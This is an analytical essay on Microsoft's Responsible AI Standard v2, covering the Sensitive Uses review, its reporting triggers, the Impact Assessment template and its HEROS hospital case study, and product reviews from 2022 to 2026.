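# Sensitive Uses Review and the Impact Assessment in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard v2

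## How Microsoft came to require reports of Sensitive Uses, 2018 to June 2022

The Responsible AI Standard is the set of internal rules that Microsoft's teams follow when they build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Microsoft (2022) published the second version in June of that year as *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2*. Under v2, every team must complete an Impact Assessment, a form that records what a system is for, whom it affects, what harm it might do and how the team plans to prevent that harm. Teams must also report any "Sensitive Use" to a central body, the Office of Responsible AI, which can add further requirements. A Sensitive Use is a use or misuse of an AI system that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard, so v2 is no longer in force.

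Both the duty to report and the review that follows a report predate v2. Microsoft was already turning down AI projects on ethical grounds in 2018, and by January 2021 its staff had to report sensitive cases. The change in June 2022 was narrower, and identifying it takes some care because Microsoft issued the first version of the Standard only to its own employees.

### Six principles, a committee and an office

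The rules rest on six principles that Microsoft set out in its 2018 book *The Future Computed*: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, a short paper from 2020, traces them to an earlier set from 2016. Such lists were common by 2020. In *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum*, the industry analyst Nicholas McQuire counted more than 30 in the tech industry and thought many of them were too abstract to help customers in practice.

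The Aether Committee, an internal advisory committee on AI ethics, was the first group responsible for putting the principles into practice. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016 (McQuire gives the year as 2017). According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, the committee's Sensitive Uses Working Group proposed criteria in 2017 for identifying AI applications that needed special review before deployment. The working group heard the cases and passed the novel ones to the full committee. The committee took questions with no settled answer to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and their trade-offs.

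In 2019 Aether helped to set up the Office of Responsible AI, and the reviews moved there. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, became its head. The Office writes the company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to follow them, handles sensitive cases, and works on public policy. At the Brussels forum McQuire attended, Crampton said two embarrassments had been "instrumental" in shaping the new arrangements: the chatbot Tay in 2016, and facial recognition software that in 2018 failed to recognise certain skin tones. In the engineering and sales teams, the Office relies on Responsible AI Champs, whom company leaders appoint to spot problems and help colleagues through the process.

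The first version of the Standard followed in the autumn of 2019. Ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams tried it out, and Crampton described their reactions in *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*, a post that Microsoft (2021) published that January. The teams liked the Standard's examples of how problems with AI can arise, but they sometimes struggled with the "open-endedness" of its considerations. They asked for concrete requirements and criteria, tools and templates, and a closer fit with the way they already built software. The main trouble seems to have been that engineers couldn't tell from a list of considerations when they had considered them enough.

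By the time of the post, Microsoft was showing employees a preview of version two. According to Microsoft's reference guide to the sources used for v2, a core group of more than 30 people wrote it, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers. In the guide, Microsoft credits v2's layered structure, in which principles break down into goals and goals into requirements, partly to a 2020 German report on making AI ethics operational. Failures in Microsoft's own products also influenced v2. In its announcement of v2, Microsoft cited a March 2020 academic study that found speech-to-text systems across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft concluded that its testing before release had not covered enough of the ways people speak, and the steps it took to fix the product became a model for the fairness rules in v2.

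### The early review and the police case

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an undated training page, illustrates the review with a single case. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify who prisoners were as they moved around inside.

The review had three stages, which Microsoft calls identification, assessment and mitigation. In the identification stage, an ordinary employee, as likely a salesperson as an engineer, notices that a project falls into one of the sensitive categories and reports it through a central submission tool, which sends the report to the local Champ. In this case, an employee reported all three purposes.

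During assessment, the Champ gathers the facts with the Office and the project team, works through a guided process on the system's effects on individuals and society, and looks for earlier cases that already supply an answer. The Champ takes a case to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group only when no guidance exists or the case needs more expertise. All three police requests went to the Working Group.

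In the mitigation stage, the working group first recommends ways to deal with the risks. The full Aether Committee ranks above the group, and the company's Senior Leadership Team ranks above the committee and decides novel, high-impact cases. The Champ and the Office then advise the project team. They may propose technical safeguards, training, or a narrower project, and have sometimes advised a team not to go ahead.

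The working group rejected one part of the police request and allowed the other. It would not support face scans at traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" was mature enough to contain the harm when the system made a mistake. The training page cites research showing that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often, which can lead to wrongful arrests when police use them on patrol. Microsoft explained this to the agency, which dropped the idea. The group allowed a proof of concept inside the prisons, with conditions. People had to keep appropriate control over the system, and Microsoft and the customer had to exchange feedback. The customer also had to train the staff who would use the system and return to Microsoft before deploying it for anything else.

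Microsoft gave the same customer two different answers about the same technology because a prison corridor is a more controlled place than a roadside. This is the reasoning behind a review of *uses*, since a rule on facial recognition itself would have had to allow or refuse all three requests.

Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* reports a similar account that Brad Smith gave at Stanford University in April 2019. He said Microsoft had refused a police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and check it against a database of suspects. Microsoft also refused to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated not free, but it did supply the technology to an American prison. Crampton's post for Microsoft adds that the police department was in California,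 that the plan involved body-worn and dashboard cameras, and that Microsoft had ruled out this use "as early as 2018".

Smith's case and the training case may be the same, but this is a guess, because neither account names the customer. On the training page, the Office of Responsible AI helps to assess the request, but the Office did not exist in 2018. The outcomes also differ slightly, since Smith described a refusal, whereas the customer on the training page withdrew after hearing Microsoft's objections. Smith also spoke of the police agency and the prison as though they were separate customers. The training page may describe a different case, or it may retell Smith's case in the terms of a later procedure.

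### The three triggers

The review depends on someone recognising a case as sensitive. Microsoft uses three tests for this, which it calls triggers, and their wording has changed. The training page lists them as "denial of consequential services", "risk of harm" and "infringement on human rights". The June 2022 version is in the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*, the blank form that Microsoft (2022) released with the Standard.

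| Subject of the trigger | Wording on the training page | Wording of June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Services and life opportunities | Use might directly result in the denial of consequential services or support, such as finance, housing, insurance, education, employment or healthcare | Use or misuse could affect legal status, legal rights, or access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, or the terms on which these are provided |
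| Injury | Use might create a significant risk of physical, emotional or psychological harm | Use or misuse could result in significant physical or psychological injury |
| Human rights | Use might significantly restrict personal freedom, expression, assembly, privacy and the like | Use or misuse could restrict, infringe upon or undermine a person's ability to realise their human rights |

The training page is undated, but Crampton's remarks in Brussels show which wording is older. Information Age reports that she named the same three categories, in nearly the same words, at a Microsoft event after the European Commission published its white paper on AI. This was apparently the forum that McQuire attended in early 2020, two weeks after the white paper came out. Crampton's example of a denied service was a loan application that fails because software misidentifies the applicant. For human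 rights, she mentioned city-wide surveillance in a country with a weak record.

Microsoft had replaced the "denial" wording by 15 September 2021, at least nine months before v2 came out. On that day Microsoft (2021) wrote to the US standards agency NIST, which was preparing guidance on AI risk, and described reviews of systems that may adversely affect "legal rights or life opportunities", cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights.

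The change matters most for services and life opportunities. Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant but charges some of them more. Under the older wording, a team could honestly decide that it had nothing to report, because nobody is denied a loan. The 2022 wording covers the terms of the loan as well as access to it, so the model is clearly a Sensitive Use. The new wording also adds legal status and misuse, and the latter requires a team to think about what people might do with a system against its designers' wishes. A hiring tool that works as planned can still be a Sensitive Use because of what a careless employer could do with it.

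The 2022 text on injury omits "emotional" harm and the training page's remark that almost any scenario involving children or other vulnerable people counts. "Significant" now describes the injury instead of the risk, so a small chance of a grave injury fits the new text more easily than the old one, while a large chance of a minor upset fits it less well. The text on human rights no longer has the qualifier at all, and the template adds that AI "can affect nearly every internationally recognized human right", which, read literally, covers a great many systems.

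The page on Eric Horvitz's website describes the definition of sensitive uses as "remarkably stable" since the criteria were first proposed, which is fair for the three subjects but not for the threshold. On that page, a use is sensitive only if it has a "significant probability" of one of the listed effects, whereas in the template it is enough that the use "could" have one. A team deciding whether to report a borderline system would therefore reach different conclusions under the two texts.

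### The Standard of 2022 and its first two Goals

V2 sorts its rules into 17 Goals under the six principles. Each Goal states an outcome for AI systems. Five Goals belong to accountability (A1 to A5), three each to transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety, two to privacy and security, and one to inclusiveness. Most Goals have numbered requirements, often with recommended tools. The privacy, security and inclusiveness Goals have no requirements and instead refer teams to other company policies. Nine of the 17 Goals apply to every AI system. Some of the rest apply only to particular kinds, such as systems that help to allocate jobs, housing or insurance.

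Goal A1 covers the Impact Assessment. A1.1 requires a team to complete it early, typically while defining the product, using the Office's template. Under A1.2, the team must go through the completed form with reviewers and get all the approvals it needs from them before development starts. A1.3 requires the team to update the form at least once a year, and whenever it adds an intended use (a use it designs and tests for) or moves the system to a new release stage.

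The team's own part of Microsoft names the reviewers in A1.2 under its compliance process, and they need not come from the Office of Responsible AI. If a system meets no trigger, the whole assessment can take place without the Office seeing it.

The Office becomes involved at Goal A2. A2.1 requires teams to check the system against the list of Restricted Uses, which the Office has put under specific limits. If the system matches one, the team records the match in the Impact Assessment and follows the rules for that use. The list is not in the public edition of the Standard. The list also changes over time, and in the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* Microsoft (2022) tells teams to consult it every time they complete or review an assessment.

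A2.2 requires the team to answer the template's questions about the three triggers. If the system meets the definition of a Sensitive Use, the team must report it to the Office and follow any additional requirements from the review. A2.2 sets no deadline for the report, though the guide calls for one "as early as possible". It also does not mention a power to forbid a project or specify what happens if the Office advises the team to stop.

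A2.3 requires teams to repeat both checks at least once a year. They must report a system that now counts as a Sensitive Use, and notify the Office if a system now falls under a Restricted Use. A2.1 does not require that notification at the first check. Since the Office can extend its list at any time, a product that was unrestricted at launch can become restricted even if its code hasn't changed, and its team would find out through the yearly check.

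Under A2.2, the team building a system makes the initial decision about whether it is sensitive. The Office does not screen Microsoft's AI projects itself. In the guide's worked example, an invented system for allocating hospital beds, the team compares its list of uses with the triggers, concludes that all the uses are Sensitive Uses and submits the system for review. But a team with a launch date to meet has a reason to read the triggers more narrowly, and if it answers "no" to all three, A2 requires nothing more of it until the next yearly check. The reviewers under A1.2 will see the answers, and Champs or salespeople may raise a case on their own, but these safeguards depend on colleagues noticing. The wide wording of 2022 probably helps, because it is harder to argue honestly that a system *could not* affect anyone's access to credit than that it will not directly deny someone a loan.

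The Office stays involved after a team reports a system. Under many Goals, teams must set Responsible Release Criteria, the targets a system should meet before release. A5.7, on human oversight, and T1.6, on whether people can make sense of a system's outputs, require a team that misses its criteria to consult its named reviewers. For a Sensitive Use, the team must consult the Office too, and draw up a plan for managing the gap until it can be closed. RS3.6 applies the same rule when a system later stops meeting its targets.

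RS3.4 gives the Office more authority than the other three requirements, which only call for consulting it. RS3.4 covers Sensitive Uses that demand more of a system than its intended uses or normal operating range do. The team must run an evaluation specific to that use, and if the system cannot meet the criteria, the Office will review the results and "decide how to proceed". Two more provisions, RS3.2 and RS3.9, send high-priority and unresolved problems to the Office whether or not the system is a Sensitive Use.

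This scheme has an odd gap on fairness. Goal F2 governs systems that allocate credit, jobs, housing and similar goods, which are nearly the same systems that the life-opportunities trigger covers. If testing before release shows that such a system treats groups unequally, F2.6 requires the team to rework the design and consult its attorney about the trade-offs, but nothing in F2 sends the team back to the Office. The initial Sensitive Uses review may have imposed conditions on fairness. After release, RS3.6 brings in the Office if the system no longer meets its fairness targets.

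### What became mandatory in 2022

Microsoft required staff to report sensitive uses before it released v2. Its announcement of v2 called the Sensitive Uses review "required by the Responsible AI Standard", which, read alone, could suggest that the duty was new. But Crampton's post of January 2021, when v2 was only a preview, said that staff already had to report to the Office any use case that met the criteria. The post also called the impact assessment a requirement of the Standard. It said that Microsoft had handled more than 200 Sensitive Uses reviews since July 2019, with a rise after March 2020 as customers turned to AI during the pandemic. More than 145,000 employees had taken a mandatory course in 2020 that covered the process.

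Later evidence is consistent with this. In a September 2021 letter to NIST, Microsoft wrote that teams conduct an impact assessment for each system and must document it, and that cases which meet the criteria must undergo review. Owen Larter of Microsoft later described the Standard, the three triggers and the review to a Canadian parliamentary committee studying facial recognition. He said that when a project hits a trigger, a governance team reviews "whether we can move forward", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2022) dates the meeting to 5 May 2022, a month before v2 became public.

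Less was therefore new in June 2022 than the announcement might suggest. The clearest change was that Microsoft published the duty as a numbered requirement, so people outside the company could read it and hold the company to it. V2 also ties the duty to a form that every team has to fill in. Teams must answer "yes" or "no" for each trigger, whereas earlier accounts mostly describe an employee noticing a problem and reporting it. V2 also addresses the pilot teams' complaint about open-endedness, because A2.2 is a specific instruction and a team can tell whether it has followed it.

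The yearly recheck in A2.3 and the later returns to the Office under A5.7, T1.6, RS3.4 and RS3.6 may be new as well. They do not appear in Microsoft's 2021 descriptions of the process, but those descriptions are short, and this cannot be confirmed without the text of the 2019 Standard. Microsoft was still rolling out the new rules across the company when it published them in June 2022, so some teams may not yet have been following them.

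## The Impact Assessment template and guide of June 2022

The Impact Assessment template is a 17-page form of mostly empty tables. Microsoft released it with a 42-page guide that explains the questions and includes group exercises and an invented case study. According to Microsoft's reference guide, the Office of Responsible AI developed both documents with support from the group that wrote v2. A team uses the guide to discuss a topic and then records the highlights in the template.

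Microsoft states on the covers of both documents that it published them to share what it had learned, get feedback, and contribute to the discussion about better norms for AI. When it launched v2, it wrote that the assessments had "proven valuable" in making teams examine a system's stakeholders, benefits and harms at the earliest stages of design. It gave no supporting figures or examples.

Under the terms of use, readers may copy and use the template and guide for their "internal, reference purposes". Microsoft supplies both documents "as-is" and grants no rights to the intellectual property in its products. A company can presumably fill in a copy for its own project, but the terms don't give permission to publish or sell an adapted version. Microsoft includes both documents in its online list of responsible AI tools, and *Responsible AI*, an undated Microsoft article on its IT department,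 recommends them to organisations that want their own assessment process.

### The five sections of the form

In the Standard, Microsoft marks the requirements that a team meets through the Impact Assessment, so most questions can be traced to a Goal.

| Section of the template | What the team records | Main Goals served |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System information | Who is building the system and who will review the form; what the system does, why and where; its intended uses | A1 |
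| 2. Intended uses | For each intended use: fitness for purpose, stakeholders, benefits, harms, groups at risk of unfair treatment, and four ratings | A3, A5, T1, T2, T3, F1, F2, F3 |
| 3. Adverse impact | Restricted Uses, unsupported uses, limitations, failures, misuse and Sensitive Uses | A2, T2, RS1, RS2 |
| 4. Data requirements | What data the system needs, and whether existing data sets are suitable | A4 |
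| 5. Summary of impact | All the harms with planned mitigations, the Goals that apply, and sign-off | A1 |

In section 1, the team introduces the system to reviewers who know the basics of AI but nothing about this product. The team names the reviewers, gives dates for seven stages from planning to retirement, and describes the system's purpose and features in plain language. It also lists the regions and languages the system covers now, will cover in the next release, and might cover later. Microsoft wants languages listed by region ("British English") because where a system is deployed affects which groups of people need attention under the fairness Goals.

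The section ends with question 1.8, on intended uses. For each use, teams state who will use the system, for what, and where. One feature can have several uses. Software that identifies a face, for example, might open an office door or personalise a visit to a hotel lobby. Microsoft tells teams to separate uses that have different purposes, since the harms are likely to differ, and to merge those with similar users, tasks and settings.

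The team then completes all of section 2 for each intended use. Question 2.1, which serves Goal A3, concerns whether the system will solve its intended problem. One of the guide's examples of a poor fit is a system that treats pictures of smiling people as evidence of their emotions, even though emotions, unlike smiles, are not visible. The guide is less strict about proof, since its examples of acceptable evidence include not only experiments and surveys but also "marketing reports or trend analyses", which may show that customers want a product but can hardly show that its outputs are valid.

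Question 2.2 is a table of stakeholders and the possible benefits and harms for each. Microsoft calls it one of the most important parts of the assessment. In question 2.3, the team names the people relevant to particular Goals: those who oversee the system (A5), those who use it to make decisions and those affected by the decisions (T1), those who choose the system or build on it (T2), and those who might mistake it for a human or its output for authentic content (T3).

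Question 2.4 covers the three fairness Goals. F1 concerns quality of service, for example when a language system works less well for people using their second language. F2 concerns the allocation of resources and opportunities, for example when a hiring system is biased against women. F3 concerns how a system represents people, for example when it captions only pictures of white men as "CEO". For every Goal that applies, the team lists the stakeholders affected, the demographic groups it will prioritise, and how the system might affect each group.

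The last four questions in section 2 are multiple choice.

| Question in the Microsoft template | Lowest option | Options between | Highest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Technology readiness | Basic research supports the AI, but it has no large-scale deployment for similar uses | Evidence of feasibility for similar uses; first validation of some components; first validation of the whole system | The whole system is in use for every intended use, under conditions confirmed by testing and production |
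| 2.6 Task complexity | Simple: people would easily agree on the right answer, as with spell-checking | Moderate: a few subjective categories, as with autocomplete | Complex: people would struggle to agree, as with generated prose |
| 2.7 Role of humans | People only troubleshoot after an alert | The system supports a hand-off to people; it requires a hand-off; it proceeds unless a person intervenes | The system does nothing until a person approves |
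| 2.8 Deployment environment | Simple: static, with few kinds of input | Moderate: some surprises, but little risk to people | Complex: open and unpredictable, as on social media |

Microsoft illustrates all five options for the role of humans with a program that generates keywords from text. At the first and most automated level, the program alerts the operator only to errors, such as a file in the wrong format. At the second level, administrators can choose to turn on an alert for low-confidence keywords, and at the third, that alert is always on. At the fourth level, the operator sees the keywords before they become final, but they go through unless the operator stops them. At the fifth level, the keywords need approval before they become final.

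The Standard does not require these four ratings, and no answer automatically leads to extra testing or review. A team could report untried technology, a complex task, almost no human involvement and an unpredictable setting, and the rest of the form would be the same. In the guide, Microsoft explains only that the answers help reviewers understand the system.

Section 3 covers what could go wrong. The team lists any Restricted Uses (3.1), unsupported uses (3.2) and known limitations (3.3), then describes predictable failures (3.4) and misuse (3.5) and how each would affect stakeholders. To prompt ideas, Microsoft suggests taking a hacker's perspective, considering what a non-expert might assume, or imagining a very negative news story about the system. Its example for 3.4 is a filter for suspicious websites. If the filter blocks a legitimate site, users lose access and the owner loses traffic.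 If it misses a malicious one, users see the content, and children may suffer more than adults.

The Sensitive Use question, 3.6, comes last in this section, after the team has thought about failure and misuse. Oddly, the Microsoft template doesn't tell a team that answers "yes" to report the system. That instruction appears in the Standard and the guide, so an organisation that copied only the template would ask about Sensitive Uses without requiring any action after a "yes". A team that follows the guide, however, would see the triggers well before 3.6, because they also appear in the exercise on intended uses and in the prompts for thinking of harms. They appear again in section 5, in the prompts on mitigation.

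Section 4 has only two questions. The team first defines the data the system needs, given its uses, stakeholders and regions, then judges whether any existing data sets it plans to use for training are large enough and suitable.

In section 5, the team collects every identified harm into one table (5.1), matches each to a Goal where it can, and describes its initial ideas for mitigation. It discusses any remaining harms with potential reviewers. It then marks which Goals apply to the system (5.2) and explains any "no" for the transparency or fairness Goals. If a Goal applies, the team must meet all its requirements during development.

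Sign-off (5.3) requires the approvals described in A1.2. At minimum, the "PM", presumably the product or program manager, should check that the form is complete. Each reviewer gives a name, role and date, confirms that the document benefited from collaboration between people with different expertise, and may add comments. Reviewers don't have to state that the remaining risk is acceptable. The table of harms has no column for who will carry out a mitigation or by when. The form ends with a reminder of the updates that A1.3 requires.

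### The HEROS example

The guide's case study is the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System, or HEROS, which predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Its developers trained it on one hospital's records, which included patients' medical histories, types of surgery and lengths of stay, as well as past staffing and schedules.

The team first lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, and sorts them into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuses. Microsoft defines an unsupported use as a reasonably foreseeable use that the team has not designed or evaluated the system for, or one that the company advises customers to avoid. Misuse includes hacking a system, using it to cause harm, and using it wrongly by mistake.

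| Possible use of HEROS | Category | Where it belongs in the form |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff allocate beds to surgery patients | Intended use | 1.8 and all of section 2 |
| Administrators schedule shifts | Intended use | 1.8 and all of section 2 |
| Staff deny patients treatment because HEROS predicts that the hospital will be full | Unsupported use | 3.2 |
| Insurers deny benefits for stays longer than HEROS predicted | Unsupported use | 3.2 |
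| Staff hack into HEROS to manipulate nurses' shifts | Misuse | 3.5 |

Unsupported uses and misuses overlap. An insurer that uses a prediction to refuse a claim is arguably using the system to cause harm, which would make this a misuse. The label matters because RS1.9 in the Standard requires Microsoft to tell customers about the unsupported uses in the assessment, and the Standard has no equivalent rule for misuses. On the other hand, 3.5 requires the team to work out how a misuse would affect each stakeholder, whereas 3.2 requires only a list of unsupported uses. Refusing treatment and refusing benefits are probably the most harmful uses of HEROS, yet the form has no question about whom they would hurt. The team might still discuss them elsewhere, since one of the guide's prompts on transparency raises the possibility that hospital managers will misunderstand the system's purpose and deny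 patients treatment.

The sensitivity check does cover all five uses. None is a Restricted Use, but the team reports them all as Sensitive Uses, and Microsoft doesn't explain which trigger each one meets. Three qualify because they affect access to healthcare or insurance, and the two that involve shifts presumably qualify because they affect employment.

From here on, the guide focuses on allocating beds. The team identifies stakeholders by working through ten prompts, some for direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, and others for indirect stakeholders, who are only affected by it. Direct stakeholders include end users, people the system makes predictions about, and malicious actors. Bystanders and patients' families are indirect stakeholders. Microsoft took this division from Value Sensitive Design, a method for bringing human values into technical design, which Batya Friedman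 and David Hendry set out in a 2019 book.

One member of the HEROS team proposes patients as the end users, but a colleague objects that staff operate the system. The team merges nurses and administrators into "hospital staff" because both use the predictions for the same task. It separates emergency surgery patients from other patients because predictions are less accurate for emergency surgery, where illnesses vary more and medical histories may be missing, and because staff may be under more stress. It leaves out past patients, reasoning that their data is anonymous and the running system can't affect them.

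The team sees a benefit for patients with scheduled surgery, who could arrange things such as childcare if they knew how long they would be in hospital. It also identifies two harms. HEROS might allocate beds automatically on the basis of a wrong prediction, or staff might misread a prediction and give someone too short a stay to recover. The rating for the role of humans matters for the first harm, because assigning a bed unless someone objects is riskier than assigning it only after someone approves. The guide does not give that rating for HEROS.

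The prompt on allocation reveals a different harm. Patients with low incomes may have had short stays in the past because they couldn't afford longer ones. HEROS could learn this pattern and predict short stays for such patients even when they are seriously ill, which would reduce their access to a bed.

The team carries this harm into table 5.1 and considers two Goals. Under F1, it would compare how well HEROS performs for low-income patients and for others. Under F2, it would look for differences in the resources each group receives. It chooses F2 because the system's purpose is to allocate healthcare. The team's recorded mitigation is to evaluate the data and the system's performance for low-income patients, and to redesign the system to reduce any disparities it finds in predicted stays or in allocation.

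F2 is the better choice, for a reason that the guide leaves out. HEROS learned from how long patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. If poor patients still leave early to save money, a prediction that they will do so is accurate, so testing accuracy under F1 might not reveal the problem. F2 requires the team to set a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive a resource (F2.4) and to tell customers about any difference that remains (F2.9). Even so, equal rates would not be enough if low-income patients are sicker on average and need more care. Goal A3 addresses the underlying mistake more directly, because A3.2 requires the team to document how well a model's output represents what it is supposed to represent.

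The mitigation also has a practical gap. To compare patients by income, the team has to know who has a low income, but the guide's description of the training data doesn't mention income. F2.2 requires teams to collect more data where their data sets don't adequately cover the groups at risk, but the example doesn't include this step.

On a strict reading of the guide's prompts, the completed row should list Goal A2 as well as F2. According to those prompts, harms that result from Sensitive Uses "must be mitigated by guidance" from the Office's Sensitive Uses team, under Goal A2. The HEROS team has already decided that allocating beds is a Sensitive Use, and losing access to a bed is a harm to healthcare. The omission may be only a simplification, since the system has gone to the Office for review anyway, but a team copying the example could conclude that meeting F2 is sufficient.

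### Where the design works and where it doesn't

Microsoft begins with intended uses because a system's effect on people depends on them. HEROS supports this view, since the team could hardly have found the harm to low-income patients by examining the model alone. The model predicts a number of days, and the harm arises only when a hospital allocates beds according to that number.

This approach suits a product with a known purpose better than a platform technology, which customers build into many products of their own. For platforms, Microsoft tells the team to list "one or a few examples" of uses, and it accepts stakeholders as vague as "end user". The examples then determine what the team examines in detail. But the same technology can carry different risks in different settings, as it did in the police case. If a team developing facial recognition listed only office doors and hotel lobbies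 as intended uses, it would complete section 2 for those places. Police use would appear in the assessment only if someone thought of it while listing unsupported uses or misuses.

Other rules reduce this problem. Under RS3.3, a team that decides to support a new use must add it to the assessment, and customers of a platform service receive a Transparency Note that describes the service's intended uses and limits. These measures depend on Microsoft learning of new uses and on customers reading the note. The rewritten Standard has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes static assessments as less effective for systems whose behaviour changes as they run.

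The form also produces no numerical risk score. The guide doesn't explain why, but its advice to teams suggests a reason. Microsoft describes the assessment as a chance to "pause and explore", and tells teams that the more they write, the easier it will be for reviewers to help. A team that expected a score might write less, or choose its answers to stay below a threshold. Without a score, however, assessments are hard to compare. Nobody can rank systems by risk without reading the forms, and a reviewer who thinks a team has underestimated a harm has no agreed scale to refer to.

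The more serious weakness, in my absence of a better word for it, is who takes part.

Team members do the exercises, and reviewers at sign-off confirm that people such as engineers, designers and data scientists were involved. The HEROS team decides what would help or harm surgery patients without speaking to any patients. Under all three fairness Goals in the Standard, Microsoft recommends but does not require that teams work with members of the groups at risk. For F1 it suggests a Community Jury, which Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* describes as an adaptation of the citizens' jury in which people affected by a technology learn about a project from experts, deliberate together and give feedback on its design.

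There may be practical reasons for leaving this optional. Teams complete the form before development starts, when a product may still be confidential, and a jury would be excessive for a product like a spell-checker. Neither reason applies well to a system like HEROS, which the team has already identified as sensitive. A patient who had once left hospital early because of the bill could have told the team that its length-of-stay data reflected patients' ability to pay as well as their medical needs.

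## Sensitive Uses reviews since 2022 and the rewritten Standard of 2026

When Microsoft published v2 in June 2022, it also announced changes to three of its AI products, which involved synthetic voices, facial recognition, and software that guesses people's emotions from their faces. Microsoft presented all three changes as results of its responsible AI work, but it credited only the synthetic voice change directly to a Sensitive Uses review.

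### Synthetic voices, facial recognition and emotion

The Custom Neural Voice service creates a synthetic voice nearly identical to a real speaker's. The telecoms company AT&T used it for an in-store Bugs Bunny attraction, and the insurer Progressive used it to bring the voice of Flo, its advertising character, to online customer service. Someone could also misuse it to copy a voice without permission and deceive people.

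Microsoft restricted access to the service, set out acceptable uses in a Transparency Note and a code of conduct, and added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes part in creating the voice. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper from May of that year, adds that customers had to apply and state their intended use, speakers had to consent, and the service had its own terms of use. These controls still allowed "voice banking", in which people at risk of losing their voice create a synthetic copy for later. Refusing to sell the technology at all would have prevented this use as well as the fraud.

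Microsoft planned similar controls for facial recognition. After a transition period for existing customers, it would offer the service only to partners and "managed" customers (those who work directly with a Microsoft account team), and only for uses on a predefined list. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the restrictions on both services, which were still in place. Government agencies had to meet strict criteria to get facial recognition, and customers could not use Custom Neural Voice to impersonate politicians in a way that might mislead the public.

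The third change removed features of Azure Face, Microsoft's face analysis service, that inferred emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. Microsoft's stated reasons for removing emotion inference were the lack of scientific agreement about what an emotion is, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and demographic groups, and privacy. Microsoft said it would not provide "open-ended API access" to the feature, which would have let developers add it to their own software for almost any purpose. It did not rule out other systems that infer emotions, but promised to analyse them carefully.

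Microsoft explained each change differently. It attributed the voice controls to a review under its responsible AI program, "including the Sensitive Uses review process". It based the facial recognition limits on what it had learned from Custom Neural Voice, so the Sensitive Uses review contributed somewhat to those limits, though indirectly. It withdrew the emotion features to bring Azure Face into line with the Standard, citing the rules on fitness for purpose (Goal A3). In explaining that withdrawal, it mentioned the Sensitive Uses process only as a source of guidance on high-impact cases.

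A year later, Microsoft credited the Sensitive Uses process with its whole Limited Access policy, which requires customers to apply to use its more sensitive platform services. It also said that Custom Neural Voice had gone through several reviews as it became more widely available, but did not say which review produced which control. Microsoft had already adopted the voice controls when it announced v2, so they are better evidence for the review process than for the wording of the new Standard.

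### Refusals and conditions

By 2023 a separate Sensitive Uses team within the Office of Responsible AI was handling the reports. The team studied the project's Impact Assessment and product documents, and worked through the issues with the project team and its Responsible AI Champion. It took novel or especially high-impact cases to a Sensitive Uses Panel of experts from across the company. This panel seems to have replaced the Aether working group. At the end of a review, the team issued requirements beyond those in the Standard, which the project had to meet before going ahead.

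In *Governing AI*, Microsoft said it had "declined opportunities to build and deploy specific AI applications" as a result of Sensitive Uses reviews, but its only example was the California police case from 2018. Microsoft has not described a particular refusal from after June 2022, either there or in its later accounts of the program. There may well have been some, but the public record for these years covers almost only products that Microsoft released.

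Smart Impression is the clearest example of a review imposing conditions. The tool drafts the "impression" in a radiology report, the part that summarises the important findings. According to Microsoft, the main risk was that the draft might not match the radiologist's findings, for example by mentioning something that was not there or leaving out a finding's location in the body. The product team added several safeguards to meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements. The feature is off by default, the radiologist can edit or discard the draft, and nothing enters the patient's record until the radiologist has approved it.

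More than 100 radiologists tried the tool on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of the later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with only minor edits. Microsoft presents this as a success. The high acceptance rate may mean that the drafts were good, but it could also mean that radiologists trusted the tool too much, and Microsoft names over-reliance as a common concern in its health reviews. Microsoft also had practising radiologists check the drafts for errors, which is a better test, but it did not publish the error rates.

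In other cases it is harder to tell what the review changed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) covers Copilot for Security, which helps security analysts investigate attacks. The product team noticed through its Impact Assessment that the tool might be a Sensitive Use and reported it early in development, as v2 intends. One risk was that analysts would come across offensive material or malicious code in the data. Filtering it out would have made the tool less useful, since finding such material is part of an analyst's job, so the team let analysts choose when to see it. The team also changed the product's messages to discourage over-reliance, and dealt with new problems weekly as it released the tool in phases.

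For Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's chatbot, the Sensitive Uses team organised tests in which internal and external experts tried to provoke harmful responses. One concern was that the system might mimic a real person, so the product team added a mechanism that blocks any output that sounds too different from the voices users can choose.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) adds two more cases. One is Copilot Health, which uses people's health records and data from wearable devices to help answer their questions. The product team and the Office worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without enough information. Someone who asks about calf pain, for instance, may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions and favour credible sources, and more than 250 clinicians helped to evaluate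 it. Microsoft released it to selected American adults in May 2026.

The other case is Copilot Cowork, an agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) that can send emails and manage calendars. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. It also refuses to profile people by protected characteristics or to evaluate individual employees' performance, which could affect their jobs.

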